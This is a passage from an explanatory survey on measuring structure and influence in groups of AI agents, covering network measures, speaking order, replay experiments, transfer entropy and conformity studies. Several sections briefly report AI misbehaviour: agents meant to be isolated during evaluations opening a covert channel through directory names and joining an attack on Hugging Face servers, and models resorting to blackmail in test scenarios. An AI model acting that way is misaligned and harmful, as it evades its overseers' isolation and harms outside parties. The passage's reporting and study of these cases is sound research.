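Degree centrality is the share of the other members that an agent is linked to. It is 4/4, or 1, for the coordinator and 1/4 for each worker. Betweenness centrality is the share of shortest routes between other members that pass through an agent. The four workers form six pairs, and every route between them passes through the coordinator, so its betweenness is also 1, while the workers' is 0. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of an agent's contacts that are linked to each other, which is 0 for the coordinator. The average path length is 1.6 steps, because four pairs of agents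 are one step apart and six are two steps apart.

The coordinator has the highest possible centrality even if it sends four empty messages and the workers reply with nonsense. In a group chat where everyone has spoken, every agent has a degree centrality of 1, a betweenness of 0 and a clustering coefficient of 1, regardless of what the messages contain. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) reports this problem in predicting which events in a log had the largest effects. Centrality was a good predictor for some logs, but it was nearly constant for chains, so it could not rank the events in them.

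Network measures are still useful for describing a design. For *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), researchers selected networks with extreme properties before the agents interacted, including one with an average clustering coefficient of 0.01 and another with 0.98. These values describe the experimental conditions, so only the agents' behavior under each condition is a finding about the agents.

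To learn something about the agents from a network measure, a researcher has to compare it with the value that the design alone would produce. The researcher can estimate that value by generating artificial logs with the same topology and turn schedule but with every remaining choice made at random. In the example, the design leaves no choice open, so the artificial logs would all match the real one and the researcher would learn nothing about the agents from the measures.

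Suppose instead that the coordinator has 40 tasks and can give each one to any worker. Random assignment would give each worker about ten, and at least one worker would receive 22 or more in only about one run in 5,000. If one worker receives 22, the coordinator has probably favoured it, unless that worker is the only one with a tool that many tasks need, such as a web browser. In that case, the artificial logs should be generated by assigning each task at random among only the workers that have the tools for it.

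### Speaking order

The turn schedule can mislead methods that infer leadership from delays, and it can also change which agents actually have influence. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested the effect on influence in debates between two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, using ten pairs of models and about 800 multiple-choice questions. The agents answered in a fixed order for four rounds, with the stronger agent speaking either first or last. Each agent read everything that had come before, and the majority of final answers decided the result.

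When the two sides had given different answers alone and the debate ended with one of those answers, the stronger agent's answer won 79.84% of the time if that agent spoke first and 58.83% if it spoke last. Accuracy over all questions was 68.78% when the stronger agent spoke first and 66.43% when it spoke last, compared with 62.32% for the stronger model alone. A prompt that made the stronger agent less agreeable restored almost half of the influence it had lost by speaking last.

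Speaking first may explain only part of this difference. The two weaker agents always spoke consecutively, so a stronger agent in last place usually faced two copies that had already had a chance to agree. Xu and colleagues did not test the middle position, which would help separate the effect of speaking early from that of facing a majority. They also cite a study in which later opinions had more influence, but in that study the agents had formed their opinions independently and only the order of presentation changed.

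The effects of speaking order can also fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders of a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. In the early rounds, all three agents expressed more right-leaning attitudes when the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning ones when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, the difference had mostly disappeared.

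Researchers can estimate how choosing in sequence affects agents by repeating the sequence and by hiding earlier choices from the agents. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) had agents choose items one after another while seeing how often earlier agents had recommended each item. The study compared several repetitions of this process with agents that chose independently. If the most popular item varies much more between repetitions than among independent agents, early choices have probably steered later ones.

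### Order and response

The agents in a team may all act alike because one of them gives instructions or because they respond to one another. Order can be high in both cases, but Cavagna and colleagues argue that how a group responds to a disturbance can distinguish them. If a falcon frightens a bird at the edge of a flock that follows one leader, the others will not react unless the leader also notices the falcon. In a self-organized flock, the frightened bird's turn spreads from neighbour to neighbour, and the whole flock may swerve. They therefore call response, "unlike order", the "real signature of self-organization". They inferred this from correlations across the flock, without disturbing individual birds to test it.

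With AI agents, a researcher can test response directly. Suppose a worker's search tool reports that a file is missing. The researcher saves the state of the group just before the report and runs it many times from there, half the time with the report and half without. An agent responds to the report if it makes different decisions in the two sets of runs. The runs without the report are needed because random sampling makes agents' decisions vary anyway. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a similar method to find the step that caused a failure. It resamples one step from the same model and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. *ValueFlow* (2026) pushes some agents towards one extreme of a value and measures how far an agent that reads their answers shifts in the same direction.

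The argument about flocks must be modified for these groups because the leader that Cavagna and colleagues imagine ignores its followers, while a coordinator reads its workers' reports. The coordinator can pass on the news about the missing file, and every worker may then change its plans even though the group is centrally controlled. A widespread response is therefore not enough to show that agents organize themselves.

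A further set of runs can separate the two cases. The researcher disturbs the same worker again but replaces the coordinator's messages with those from an undisturbed run. If the other workers no longer respond, information about the disturbance reached them only through the coordinator. If they still respond, it must have reached them by another route, such as a shared file. Workers with no route between them in the topology cannot respond to each other, so a missing response is informative only where a route exists.

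### Changing who meets whom

The most direct way to test what a topology does is to change it and keep the agents the same. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026) did this with a naming game like that of Flint and colleagues. For 200 rounds, a program paired up ten agents and rewarded a pair if both chose the same label out of ten nonsense options. Each agent's prompt showed its last three interactions, its last ten, or none.

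Under one rule, the program paired only agents whose preferences had been similar in the previous round. It measured preferences by the probabilities that each agent's model assigned to the ten labels. As two camps formed, the program stopped pairing agents from different camps. This rule also left some agents without partners for long periods, so Saab and Abdallah added two controls. One kept the same participants in every round but paired them at random. The other kept only the number of pairs and chose participants and partners at random. The table shows the results for groups of four different models whose agents could see past interactions.

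| Pairing rule | Runs that ended in consensus | Average share of agent pairs with the same final label |
|---|---|---|
| Similar agents only | 21 of 126 | 0.40 |
| Same participants, random partners | 31 of 126 | 0.51 |
| Same number of pairs, random participants and partners | 78 of 126 | 0.85 |

Pairing agents only with similar agents kept the groups divided, but leaving some agents without partners seems to have mattered more. The longest period that any agent spent without a partner averaged 133 rounds under the first two rules, compared with 20 under the third. Someone who saw only a log of meetings might conclude that the agents preferred similar partners, although the program had chosen every partner.

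When agents could not see past interactions, no group ended in consensus under any of these three rules. When agents had a memory, met at random, and all ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B groups ended in consensus in all 18 runs. Qwen2.5-14B groups also reached consensus at some point in all 18 runs, but kept it to the end in only six. The topology therefore determined which labels agents could learn about, while the model affected whether they adopted and kept a label. In tests with real exam questions, the pairing rule changed how right and wrong answers spread but did not reliably improve accuracy. All of these models are small and old by current standards.

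### Free roles in a fixed order

Operators can also leave part of the organization to the agents. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) compared designs that gave agents different amounts of freedom. The table shows the results of a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents. A language model scored their solutions from 0.25 to 1.

| Design | What agents read before they act | Who chooses roles | Score |
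|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Finished work of all earlier agents | Each agent | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | The coordinator's assignment | Coordinator | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | The others' stated intentions | Each agent | 0.510 |
| Shared memory | Roles from previous tasks | Each agent | 0.503 |

The sequence also beat the coordinator in a larger test with 16 agents, by 12% to 14% for each of three stronger models. The winning design had a fixed order that somebody had to choose, although the paper's subtitle says that self-organizing agents outperform designed structures. The agents with the most freedom scored lowest because they often duplicated roles.

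The designs differ in both what agents read and who chooses the roles. Only agents in the sequence could build on finished work, which Dochkina gives as the reason for their success. A fairer test of free roles would keep the sequence and compare free roles with assigned ones. A separate test of free and assigned roles found small differences that depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with assigned ones, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with assigned ones.

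Telling agents how to organize may also have little effect. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some prompts told the agents to form their own teams, others prescribed the types of team, and others made one agent the chief executive. The games were all bad, and the prompts made little difference. The choice of model mattered more. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 abandoned many conflicting pieces of code, while those on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely working on the same files. An organization chart in a prompt is therefore weaker evidence of how a group worked than a topology that a program enforces.

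Anthropic also compared two groups of agents searching code for security flaws. In one group, 45 agents shared a forum. In the other, agents worked independently, each on a fixed part of the code. The forum agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but the forum agents processed about four times as much text and could search anywhere. In the parts of the code that both groups searched, they found a similar number of flaws for the same amount of text. The groups differed most clearly in which flaws they found, with only 12 appearing on both lists.

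### Agents that choose whether to communicate

A design document may not list every route that agents can use to communicate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate during evaluations discovered that they could create directory names that other agents could read. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, although a communication topology based on the design would have shown no links between them. About 700 agents took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

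In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) cite this incident as a reason to study when agents communicate without instructions. They asked five copies of a model to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could test only a few inputs per function and was scored on its own predictions. The agents had a message board, but the prompt did not mention other agents or ask for cooperation. They worked at their own pace, with no turn schedule.

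In runs with eight tests per function and the same functions for every agent, GPT-6 Astra groups posted about 35 messages per run, Gemini 4 Argon groups 29 and Claude Fable 5.1 groups 5. GPT-6 Luna and three smaller Claude models posted nothing. Argon gained the most from the message board, averaging 0.943 with it and 0.629 without it. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to save their tests until they had a joint plan, and they waited. Fable agents mostly posted a summary after finishing their own work.

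A count of posts can overstate contact between agents. When Fable agents had 16 or 32 tests per function and all their functions in common, no agent read any of the others' posts on the board. A network drawn from posts would have linked agents that never received anything from each other. To measure contact, researchers need a record of who opened the board, which Eichhorn and colleagues kept.

The messages agents found on the board affected how much they wrote. GPT-6.1 Sol groups with 16 tests per function posted about 3.5 messages before anyone read another agent's message, whether or not the agents shared any functions. After that, they posted about 32 more if they shared all their functions and about 8 more if they shared none. This difference is good evidence of self-organized contact, because the board and the prompt were the same in both conditions.

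In another experiment, Eichhorn and colleagues removed the board and left a note in a shared folder that the prompt did not mention. The note, written as if by another agent, asked others to share data. Sol and Astra agents wrote messages in every run with four or eight tests per function. Luna agents never replied, although 149 of 150 came across the note. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. The note therefore seems to have been necessary here, so the experiment does not explain how the agents in the OpenAI incident began communicating.

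### The same society ten times

Researchers need repeated runs to see which features of an agent network recur, even when the agents choose their own contacts. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of a 50-agent society from the same starting point. All the agents ran on one Qwen model but had different personas. They had no task and could post publicly, send private messages or join group workspaces.

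In every run, agents first contacted many others and then settled on a few partners. Some pairs formed in several runs. To test whether this was only because some agents were more sociable than others, Alisch and colleagues shuffled partners but kept each agent's number of lasting partners. Pairs that recurred in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common as in the shuffled data. Like the artificial logs for a coordinator, this comparison removes what a simpler explanation already predicts.

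Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first two hours of contact stayed in touch at 1.24 times the average rate. Similar personalities did not predict which pairs would last. Particular pairs recurred more often than expected by chance only with the original model and set of personas. When agents could only post publicly, they formed larger cliques and had more lasting partners, so even freely chosen contacts partly reflected the design.

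Differences between models can also shape the networks that agents build themselves. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), agents running on stronger models attracted more links than those running on weaker models from the same family. True information spread well when the most connected agents were also the most capable, while networks that favoured less capable agents amplified false information.

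### Moltbook's network

Moltbook is a far larger case in which agents choose whom to answer, although hidden human operators prompted some of its activity. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments that some 185,000 agents wrote in Moltbook's first eight months. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 soon after launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that.

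As on Reddit, a few posts received a very large share of the comments. Discussions became wider as they grew, but hardly deeper, and the longest chain of replies typically had only three levels even in discussions with many comments. A post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit the two grow roughly in proportion. De Marzo and colleagues could not explain this difference, but it persisted when they accounted for downvotes, the age of posts and their authors' standing.

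In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook's first twelve days as a network, with a link from each commenter to the author of the post. Reciprocity, the share of links that also run the other way, was only 1.0%, compared with 82% for private messages in the society of 50 agents. The two studies count different things, so this gap does not show that Moltbook's agents were much less responsive. The natural response to a private message is a message back to the sender, which makes the link mutual. On Moltbook, the natural response to a comment is a reply beneath it, but the data contained only comments made directly on posts. A link therefore counted as mutual only if each agent had commented on a post by the other.

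Most accounts could not have had such a link, since of about 15,000, some 6,200 only posted and 4,900 only commented, while 4,000 did both. If the same number of links had connected agents at random, reciprocity would have been about 0.06%, well below the observed figure. A better baseline would keep the number of comments that each agent gave and received, as Alisch and colleagues kept each agent's number of partners. It would produce a higher value, because very active agents are more likely to be linked in both directions by chance. Missing comments also affect the result, since the site's interface returned at most 100 for each post.

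Price and colleagues also built a second network, which linked any two agents that had posted in the same community. It had about 32 million links among 10,191 agents, or about 62% of all possible pairs. A single community in which 8,000 agents had posted would produce that many links, even if none of them had read another's posts. Most of the links came from one community, m/general, which every new agent joins by default. After Price and colleagues removed all communities with more than 100 members, 804 agents remained, in 99 clusters with few links between them.

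## Measuring who influences whom

A link in Moltbook's network records that one agent commented on another's post, but not whether the comment changed what the other agent did next. Researchers who study animals cannot observe influence directly either, so they infer it from timing and prediction. The same calculations work on a message log, but some of the errors they can produce matter more for agents.

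### Delays between pigeons

Nagy, Ákos and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, fitted homing pigeons with GPS loggers that took a fix every 0.2 seconds, and recorded flocks of up to ten birds. For each pair, they compared bird i's heading at time t with bird j's heading a short time τ later, and averaged over the flight:

C(τ) = average of uᵢ(t) · uⱼ(t + τ)

The vectors u are the same unit headings used to compute polarization, so the product is 1 when the two headings match. The delay for the pair is the τ at which C is largest. If the delay is 0.4 seconds, j tends to make the same turns as i 0.4 seconds later, and i counts as the leader.

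About 63% of pairs of birds had a clear leader, with an average delay of 0.37 seconds. In 12 of 15 flights, the links from leaders to followers formed a hierarchy with no loops such as A leading B, B leading C and C leading A. Birds that led on flights around the loft also tended to lead on the way home.

Other researchers have questioned how completely a diagram of leaders and followers describes a flock. *Reciprocal relationships in collective flights of homing pigeons* (2011) found that the most common delay between two birds was zero. Such pairs have no leader, so the diagram leaves them out. The exact delays also depend on how researchers process the tracks. *Robustness of flight leadership relations in pigeons* (2016) used only moments when two birds were within 100 metres of each other, and *Entropy-production cost limits hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks* (2026)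 recalculated published delays and got slightly different values.

Leaders usually fly at the front. Yomosa, Mizuguchi and colleagues (2015), in *Coordinated Behaviour in Pigeon Flocks*, found that the order in which birds turned was strictly related to their order from front to back. Followers may be copying the birds ahead of them, or they may just be taking the same path a little later, like the particles that Perna and colleagues simulated in single file.

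### Transfer entropy in a school of fish

The delay method has another weakness. If two birds circle steadily, one may seem to copy the other although its own earlier movement would have predicted its turns just as well. Transfer entropy takes this into account by measuring only what A's past adds to B's own past:

transfer entropy from A to B = average of log₂ [p(B's next state | B's past and A's past) / p(B's next state | B's past)]

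Suppose we predict from a fish's own past movements that it has a 10% chance of turning in the next moment, and the chance rises to 40% if we also know that its neighbour has just turned. If the fish then turns, the value for that moment is log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 bits. Suppose another neighbour is still swimming straight ahead, and knowing this lowers the predicted chance from 10% to 5%. If the fish turns anyway, the value for that neighbour is log₂(0.05/0.1) = −1 bit. Single values can be negative even though the average over all moments cannot.

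In *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish*, Crosato, Jiang and colleagues (2017) calculated these single values for groups of five rummy-nose tetras in a ring-shaped tank. In ten hours of recordings, the fish made 455 collective U-turns. Transfer entropy was highest when the source fish's data came from 0.12 seconds earlier. It was low while the fish swam steadily and peaked during U-turns. When a fish turned, the values were positive for neighbours that had already turned and negative for those that had not.

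Crosato and colleagues stress that these values describe what an outside observer could predict. A high value may mean that one fish responded to the other or that both responded to something else. Only an intervention can establish which explanation is correct.

### When prediction and influence differ

Suppose a program tosses a coin every turn and posts the result in a feed. Agent A repeats each result in its next message. Agent B reads the feed one turn later than A and also repeats the result. Because the tosses are independent, B's past messages don't help predict its next one, but A's last message predicts it perfectly. Transfer entropy from A to B is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options, even though B never reads A's messages. The feed is a common driver of both agents' messages. If the log includes the feed, a researcher can condition on the feed's past as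 well as B's, and the value drops to zero. If the log omits the feed, it looks the same as a log in which B copies A.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, describe a different problem. A's state is 0 or 1 at random, and B's next state is the exclusive-or of A's and B's current states, so B switches when A is 1 and stays the same when A is 0. Transfer entropy from A to B is again 1 bit. But neither A's current state nor B's helps predict B's next state unless the other is also known. James and colleagues conclude that the bit comes from both states together, and that it is wrong to describe it as information flowing from A to B.

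A influences B here, because changing A's message always changes what B does next, but it would be wrong to say that B adopts A's view. Transfer entropy can also miss influence entirely. Suppose two workers each choose a setting at random and a verifier reports whether the settings match. Transfer entropy from either worker to the verifier is zero, although the report depends on both.

*Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018) therefore separates intrinsic, shared and synergistic dependence, which resemble the unique, redundant and synergistic information that Riedl and Rosas describe. It borrows an idea from cryptography to measure intrinsic dependence as the information that A's past and B's present share and that an eavesdropper could not work out from the rest of the system's past. In the coin example, this measure is zero only if the eavesdropper has read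 the feed, so a researcher still has to know that the feed exists.

The table compares transfer entropy with delayed mutual information, which measures how well A's last state predicts B's next state without accounting for B's past.

| Case | Delayed mutual information | Transfer entropy from A to B | Does changing A's message change B's next state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B repeats A's last random message | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes |
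| A and B repeat the same feed, B one turn later | 1 bit | 1 bit | No |
| B switches when A sends 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit | Yes |
| B reports whether A and C match | 0 bits | 0 bits | Yes |
| A and B both alternate between 0 and 1, without contact | 1 bit | 0 bits | No |

A fixed turn schedule can also create a false leader, as with the planner that always ran before the verifier. If three agents always comment on the same news item in the same order, the delay method will identify the first speaker as the leader. When two pigeons turn at the same time, the delay is zero and the method finds no leader, but it may find one in every pair of agents that speak one at a time, because their delay is never zero. Shuffling the speaking order each round solves this, because an agent that seems to lead only because of its place in the order will then come first no more often than the others.

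Speaking first can also give an agent real influence, as it did in the debates that Xu and colleagues ran. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) likewise found that the agent that opened a debate won more often than chance, whichever side it argued. But the effect depends on the task. In *CalBench* (2026), where agents negotiate meeting times, first speakers revealed more private information than later speakers and got no better schedules.

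### Short runs of text

Even where transfer entropy is the right measure, it is hard to estimate from a short log. Suppose two unrelated agents, A and B, each pick one of ten labels at random on each of 100 turns. Their previous labels can combine in 100 ways, so each combination occurs about once on average. When a combination occurs only once, B's next label seems perfectly predictable from it. Using the observed frequencies as probabilities therefore gives an estimated transfer entropy from A to B of about 1.8 bits, although the true value is zero. Recalculating with A's labels in random order shows how large an estimate chance alone produces, but a weak real influence may be impossible to distinguish from chance.

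Counting can't give usable probabilities for whole messages, because hardly any message occurs twice. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) get the probabilities from a language model instead in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*. The model calculates how likely a speaker's next message is, first with the whole conversation available and then with one other speaker's messages hidden. They call the difference, in bits per token, semantic transfer entropy.

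They applied it to 300 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. The value was 1.70 bits per token from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 in the opposite direction. This is strong evidence that persuaders steered the conversations, but not that they changed anyone's mind. A question makes its answer easier to predict, even if the person doesn't go on to donate. Messages with personal stories had lower values, but Goodall and colleagues caution that this does not mean the stories were less persuasive.

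With AI agents, a researcher could do the calculation using the agent's own model and its full logged context. The probabilities would then come from the model that produced the agent's behavior, and hiding a message from that model would come close to an experiment on the agent.

### Changing one message

A replay runs agents again from a saved point, with or without one change. The earlier test with a report of a missing file was a replay. A researcher can test whether a search agent's hotel recommendation influences a planner by running the planner 200 times with the original message and 200 times with one that recommends another hotel. Everything before the edit is identical by construction, as *Bridge Evidence* (2026) notes about its own version of the method, which deletes one document from an agent's search results. A difference too large to be chance must therefore come from the edit.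 The method gives the right answer in every row of the table above, including the two that look the same in the log.

The researcher also has to decide whether to keep the other participants' later messages fixed after the edit. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies and then repeats the user's later messages exactly as logged. This isolates how the model responds to its altered history, but the user's messages may no longer fit what the model wrote. If the other participants are agents, the researcher can let them respond to the change too, which measures its total effect on the group.

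Chance differences between runs can be larger than the effect being measured. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, had seven agents play Werewolf, a game in which players discuss who is secretly a werewolf and vote someone out. They saved 30 games at the start of each day, then replayed the days with one player's messages reworded in simpler or more elaborate language, without changing the content. In 4,335 replays, including some that tested politeness, neither kind of rewording changed how much other players trusted the speaker.

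When Li and colleagues replayed a day without changing anything, 14.2% of the other players' votes still differed from the original game. Making the language simpler or more elaborate raised this share by about two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Someone who had replayed each day only once, with the new wording, would have seen about 16% of votes change and might have attributed all of it to the wording. The share of votes that changed was about four percentage points higher with the rewordings than with a neutral paraphrase, partly because the paraphrase happened to change fewer votes than no edit at all. No difference remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

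Detecting small effects takes many runs. If an edit raises the share of runs in which a planner books a hotel from 50% to 60%, a researcher needs about 390 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Using the same random numbers in both versions, as *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) does, can reduce the noise. This requires control over how the program samples tokens and probably helps less once the two texts have diverged.

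Even at temperature zero, a model can answer an identical prompt differently depending on how many other people are using the server. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together and that the number of requests can change the order of the calculations. The order matters because computers round numbers. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. These rounding differences also shift token probabilities, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), so they can affect results at higher temperatures too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact repetition as a solvable engineering problem, but the solutions slow the server down. Researchers who use a shared service can instead alternate between the edited and unedited versions, so that changes in load affect both equally.

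An edit can also fail because it is unnatural. *Thought Branches* (2025) changed sentences in models' written reasoning in scenarios where the model might resort to blackmail. Handwritten sentences had little effect on how often the model blackmailed, but sentences resampled from the model sometimes eliminated the blackmail. The study edited a model's own reasoning, not messages from others, but it suggests that an artificial message may make an agent look less responsive than it is. One remedy is to have the original sender write the alternative. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that keeps the history fixed and samples other messages an agent could have sent.

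### What in a message has an effect

With an open-weight model, researchers can avoid much of the sampling noise by reading the probabilities of the possible answers directly. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) did this in debates between three copies of a small model. It measured the odds that an agent, after reading a message from an agent that disagreed, would adopt that agent's answer instead of keeping its own. For Qwen3.5-9B, showing only the other agent's final answer multiplied these odds by about 1.8 compared with showing no message, and showing only its reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. However, the reasoning will often have revealed the answer, because Batra and colleagues removed only the line that stated it.

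They also swapped the labels on two texts, so that an agent saw another agent's response as its own previous one. This multiplied the odds in favour of that response by 2.1 to 3.7 in the three models tested, while moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. An agent's response to a message therefore depends on who seems to have written it as well as on what it says.

In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, Liu (2026) tested whether any extra text would have the same effect as other agents' answers. Five GPT-4o agents repeatedly estimated probabilities, and their estimates shifted about 20% less between rounds when they saw the others' average. The effect disappeared when Liu replaced that average with irrelevant text from Wikipedia. But the prompt with the average also reminded each agent of its own previous estimate, which could itself have steadied its answers. Liu therefore treats the 20%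 as an upper limit on the effect of seeing the others' average.

### Effects that build up over many turns

Replays are most informative about an agent's next few actions. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of departing from the original by chance on each turn. After 20 turns, about 88% of runs will have departed from it, with or without an edit. The edit may still matter, but a researcher can detect its effect only by comparing how often each outcome occurs across many edited and unedited runs.

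Several messages can also influence a decision without any one of them being necessary. If three agents recommend the same hotel and one recommendation is enough, deleting any one recommendation changes nothing, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that none had any influence. *Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values, which average what each event contributes over every order in which the events could be added. Each of the three recommendations would get a third of the credit. The number of combinations to test doubles with every additional message, so researchers have to sample them for long discussions.

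To measure slow effects, it can be better to change who takes part than to edit a message. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) compares a model's behavior with a given partner to its behavior in conversation with itself. Batra and colleagues compared debates among three agents with runs in which each agent reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. On questions where the agents had first disagreed, the three were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, and to 1.70 to 2.10 after working alone. The comparison shows how much dependence the whole exchange created but does not identify which messages were responsible.

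### The coupling gain

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, uses edited messages to measure how strongly each model responds to others. An agent has an opinion from 0 to 100 and learns a neighbour's opinion. Yang varies the neighbour's opinion, records the agent's updated opinion and fits a straight line relating the two. The slope, called the coupling gain, is 0 if the agent ignores its neighbour and 1 if its opinion changes by as much as the neighbour's.

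The gains of five models ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so if the neighbour's opinion rises from 40 to 60, Claude's updated opinion rises by 3 points and DeepSeek's by 8.6. With 20 repetitions, the estimates were precise enough to tell the models apart, and rephrasing the prompt did not change them.

Yang then replaced the neighbour's opinion with a number attributed to no one. DeepSeek's gain was 0.47 with the neighbour's opinion and 0.50 with the unattributed number, and Claude's was 0.11 and 0.09. The gain therefore seems to measure how much an agent uses a number in its prompt, whether or not the number is another agent's opinion. None of the five models moved away from a hostile neighbour. Yang takes this as evidence that groups of such agents will not split into opposing camps unless something in the set-up makes them.

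### Averaging or the model's own answer

A group may reach consensus because its members average their opinions, or because they all move towards an answer that the model already favoured. To distinguish the two, Yang starts groups from different average opinions and checks where they end up. If p is the model's own answer and κ is the strength of its pull, from 0 to 1, then

final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × p

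Plotting final averages against starting averages gives a line with slope 1 − κ. A slope of one means the group ends, on average, where it began, and a slope of zero means it ends at the model's own answer wherever it began.

On debatable topics such as remote work and nuclear power, the final averages stayed within about 1.5 points of the starting ones. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 agents ended about 46 points lower than they began, DeepSeek groups ended 18 points lower, and Gemini groups ended almost where they started. A 2023 study by Chuang and colleagues had found consensus in such groups and attributed it to a bias towards accuracy. Yang concludes that the study conflated averaging with the models' prior answers.

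A claim whose answer lies at one end of the scale is a poor test, because opinions near zero can barely go lower. Yang therefore also used facts whose answers lie between the two ends. The table shows the slopes and each model's coupling gain.

| Model | Coupling gain | Slope, share of Earth's surface covered by water (71%) | Slope, share of water in the body (60%) | Slope, share of oxygen in air (21%) |
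|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |

Qwen groups always ended at the model's own answer, even though Qwen had the second-highest gain. Yang classes DeepSeek as a model that averages, but its slope for oxygen was closer to zero than to one. Yang also describes DeepSeek groups as averaging on a claim that vaccines are harmful, but they ended 6.5 points lower, a shift clearly not due to chance.

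Agents that ignore each other and never change their opinions will also produce a slope of one in this test, because they end where they began. A slope of one is therefore evidence of averaging only if the agents' opinions have also moved closer together.

### From pairs to groups

Yang found that the two models with the lowest coupling gains, Claude and GPT-5.5, came closest to consensus when six agents discussed an issue in ordinary language. Their groups ended with average spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points. Groups of the other three models, including DeepSeek, which had the highest gain, ended with spreads of 59 to 76 points.

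A measurement that resembled the discussion more closely gave better predictions. Yang showed an agent written arguments from a whole group and measured how far it moved towards them. This group pull was 0.22 for Claude, 0.21 for GPT-5.5 and at most 0.01 for the others. Across 16 models, including 11 with open weights, groups with a stronger pull ended with a smaller spread (a correlation of −0.70). Mixtral, one of the exceptions, had a strong pull but did not converge.

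The pairwise gain was measured with one neighbour and a number, while the group pull involved several neighbours and text, so either difference might explain the reversal. DeepSeek's gain was still 0.27 when a single neighbour presented its view as a written argument, which suggests that the number of neighbours mattered. This is hard to reconcile with standard models of opinion change, in which an agent adds up or averages its neighbours' views, so several neighbours who agree must move it at least as much as one does. Yang regards the conflict as only suggestive, because the negative relationship between gain and group pull across 15 models could be chance (p = 0.07). The groups also had only six to ten agents.

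### Whose convention wins

In groups that mix models, researchers can measure influence by which model's starting position the group adopts. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Is the Influencer?* with a naming game played by 24 agents, eight each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. Each model had its own label, a meaningless string of letters, and at the start an agent's memory contained only its model's label. In every interaction, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory, which held the last 20 labels it had heard.

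In all seven families tested, the strongest model's label won most often. When only two models took part, the larger one won 67% to 83% of games, compared with 50% by chance. In a mix of three similar-sized models from different families or generations, the shares were 39%, 36% and 25%, too close to identify a dominant model.

No label was better than another, so the larger models did not win by being right. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models repeat the majority label in their memory more consistently, which makes them slower to give up their own label while other agents drift towards it. The researchers estimated a strength for each open-weight model, and ranking the models by strength gave the same order as ranking them by win rate. But they calculated the strengths from the same games, so the match is not an independent prediction. They leave open whether one could measure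 a model's strength before the games.

### Conformity to one's own model family

Influence also depends on whether the sender appears to belong to the same group as the reader. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven other participants and varied only the labels. Without labels, models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. The rate rose to 16.7% when labels placed the participants in the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when labels placed them in another group.

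These figures combine three kinds of group. When the labels named model families, conformity was 16.4% for the model's own family and 6.9% for GPT models. The fall for GPT labels was significant. The rise for own-family labels was not, although it appeared in 10 of the 12 models and became significant when Soffer and colleagues excluded one unusually conformist model. That evidence is weaker because they chose which model to exclude after seeing the results. The evidence that models resisted answers from another family is clearer.

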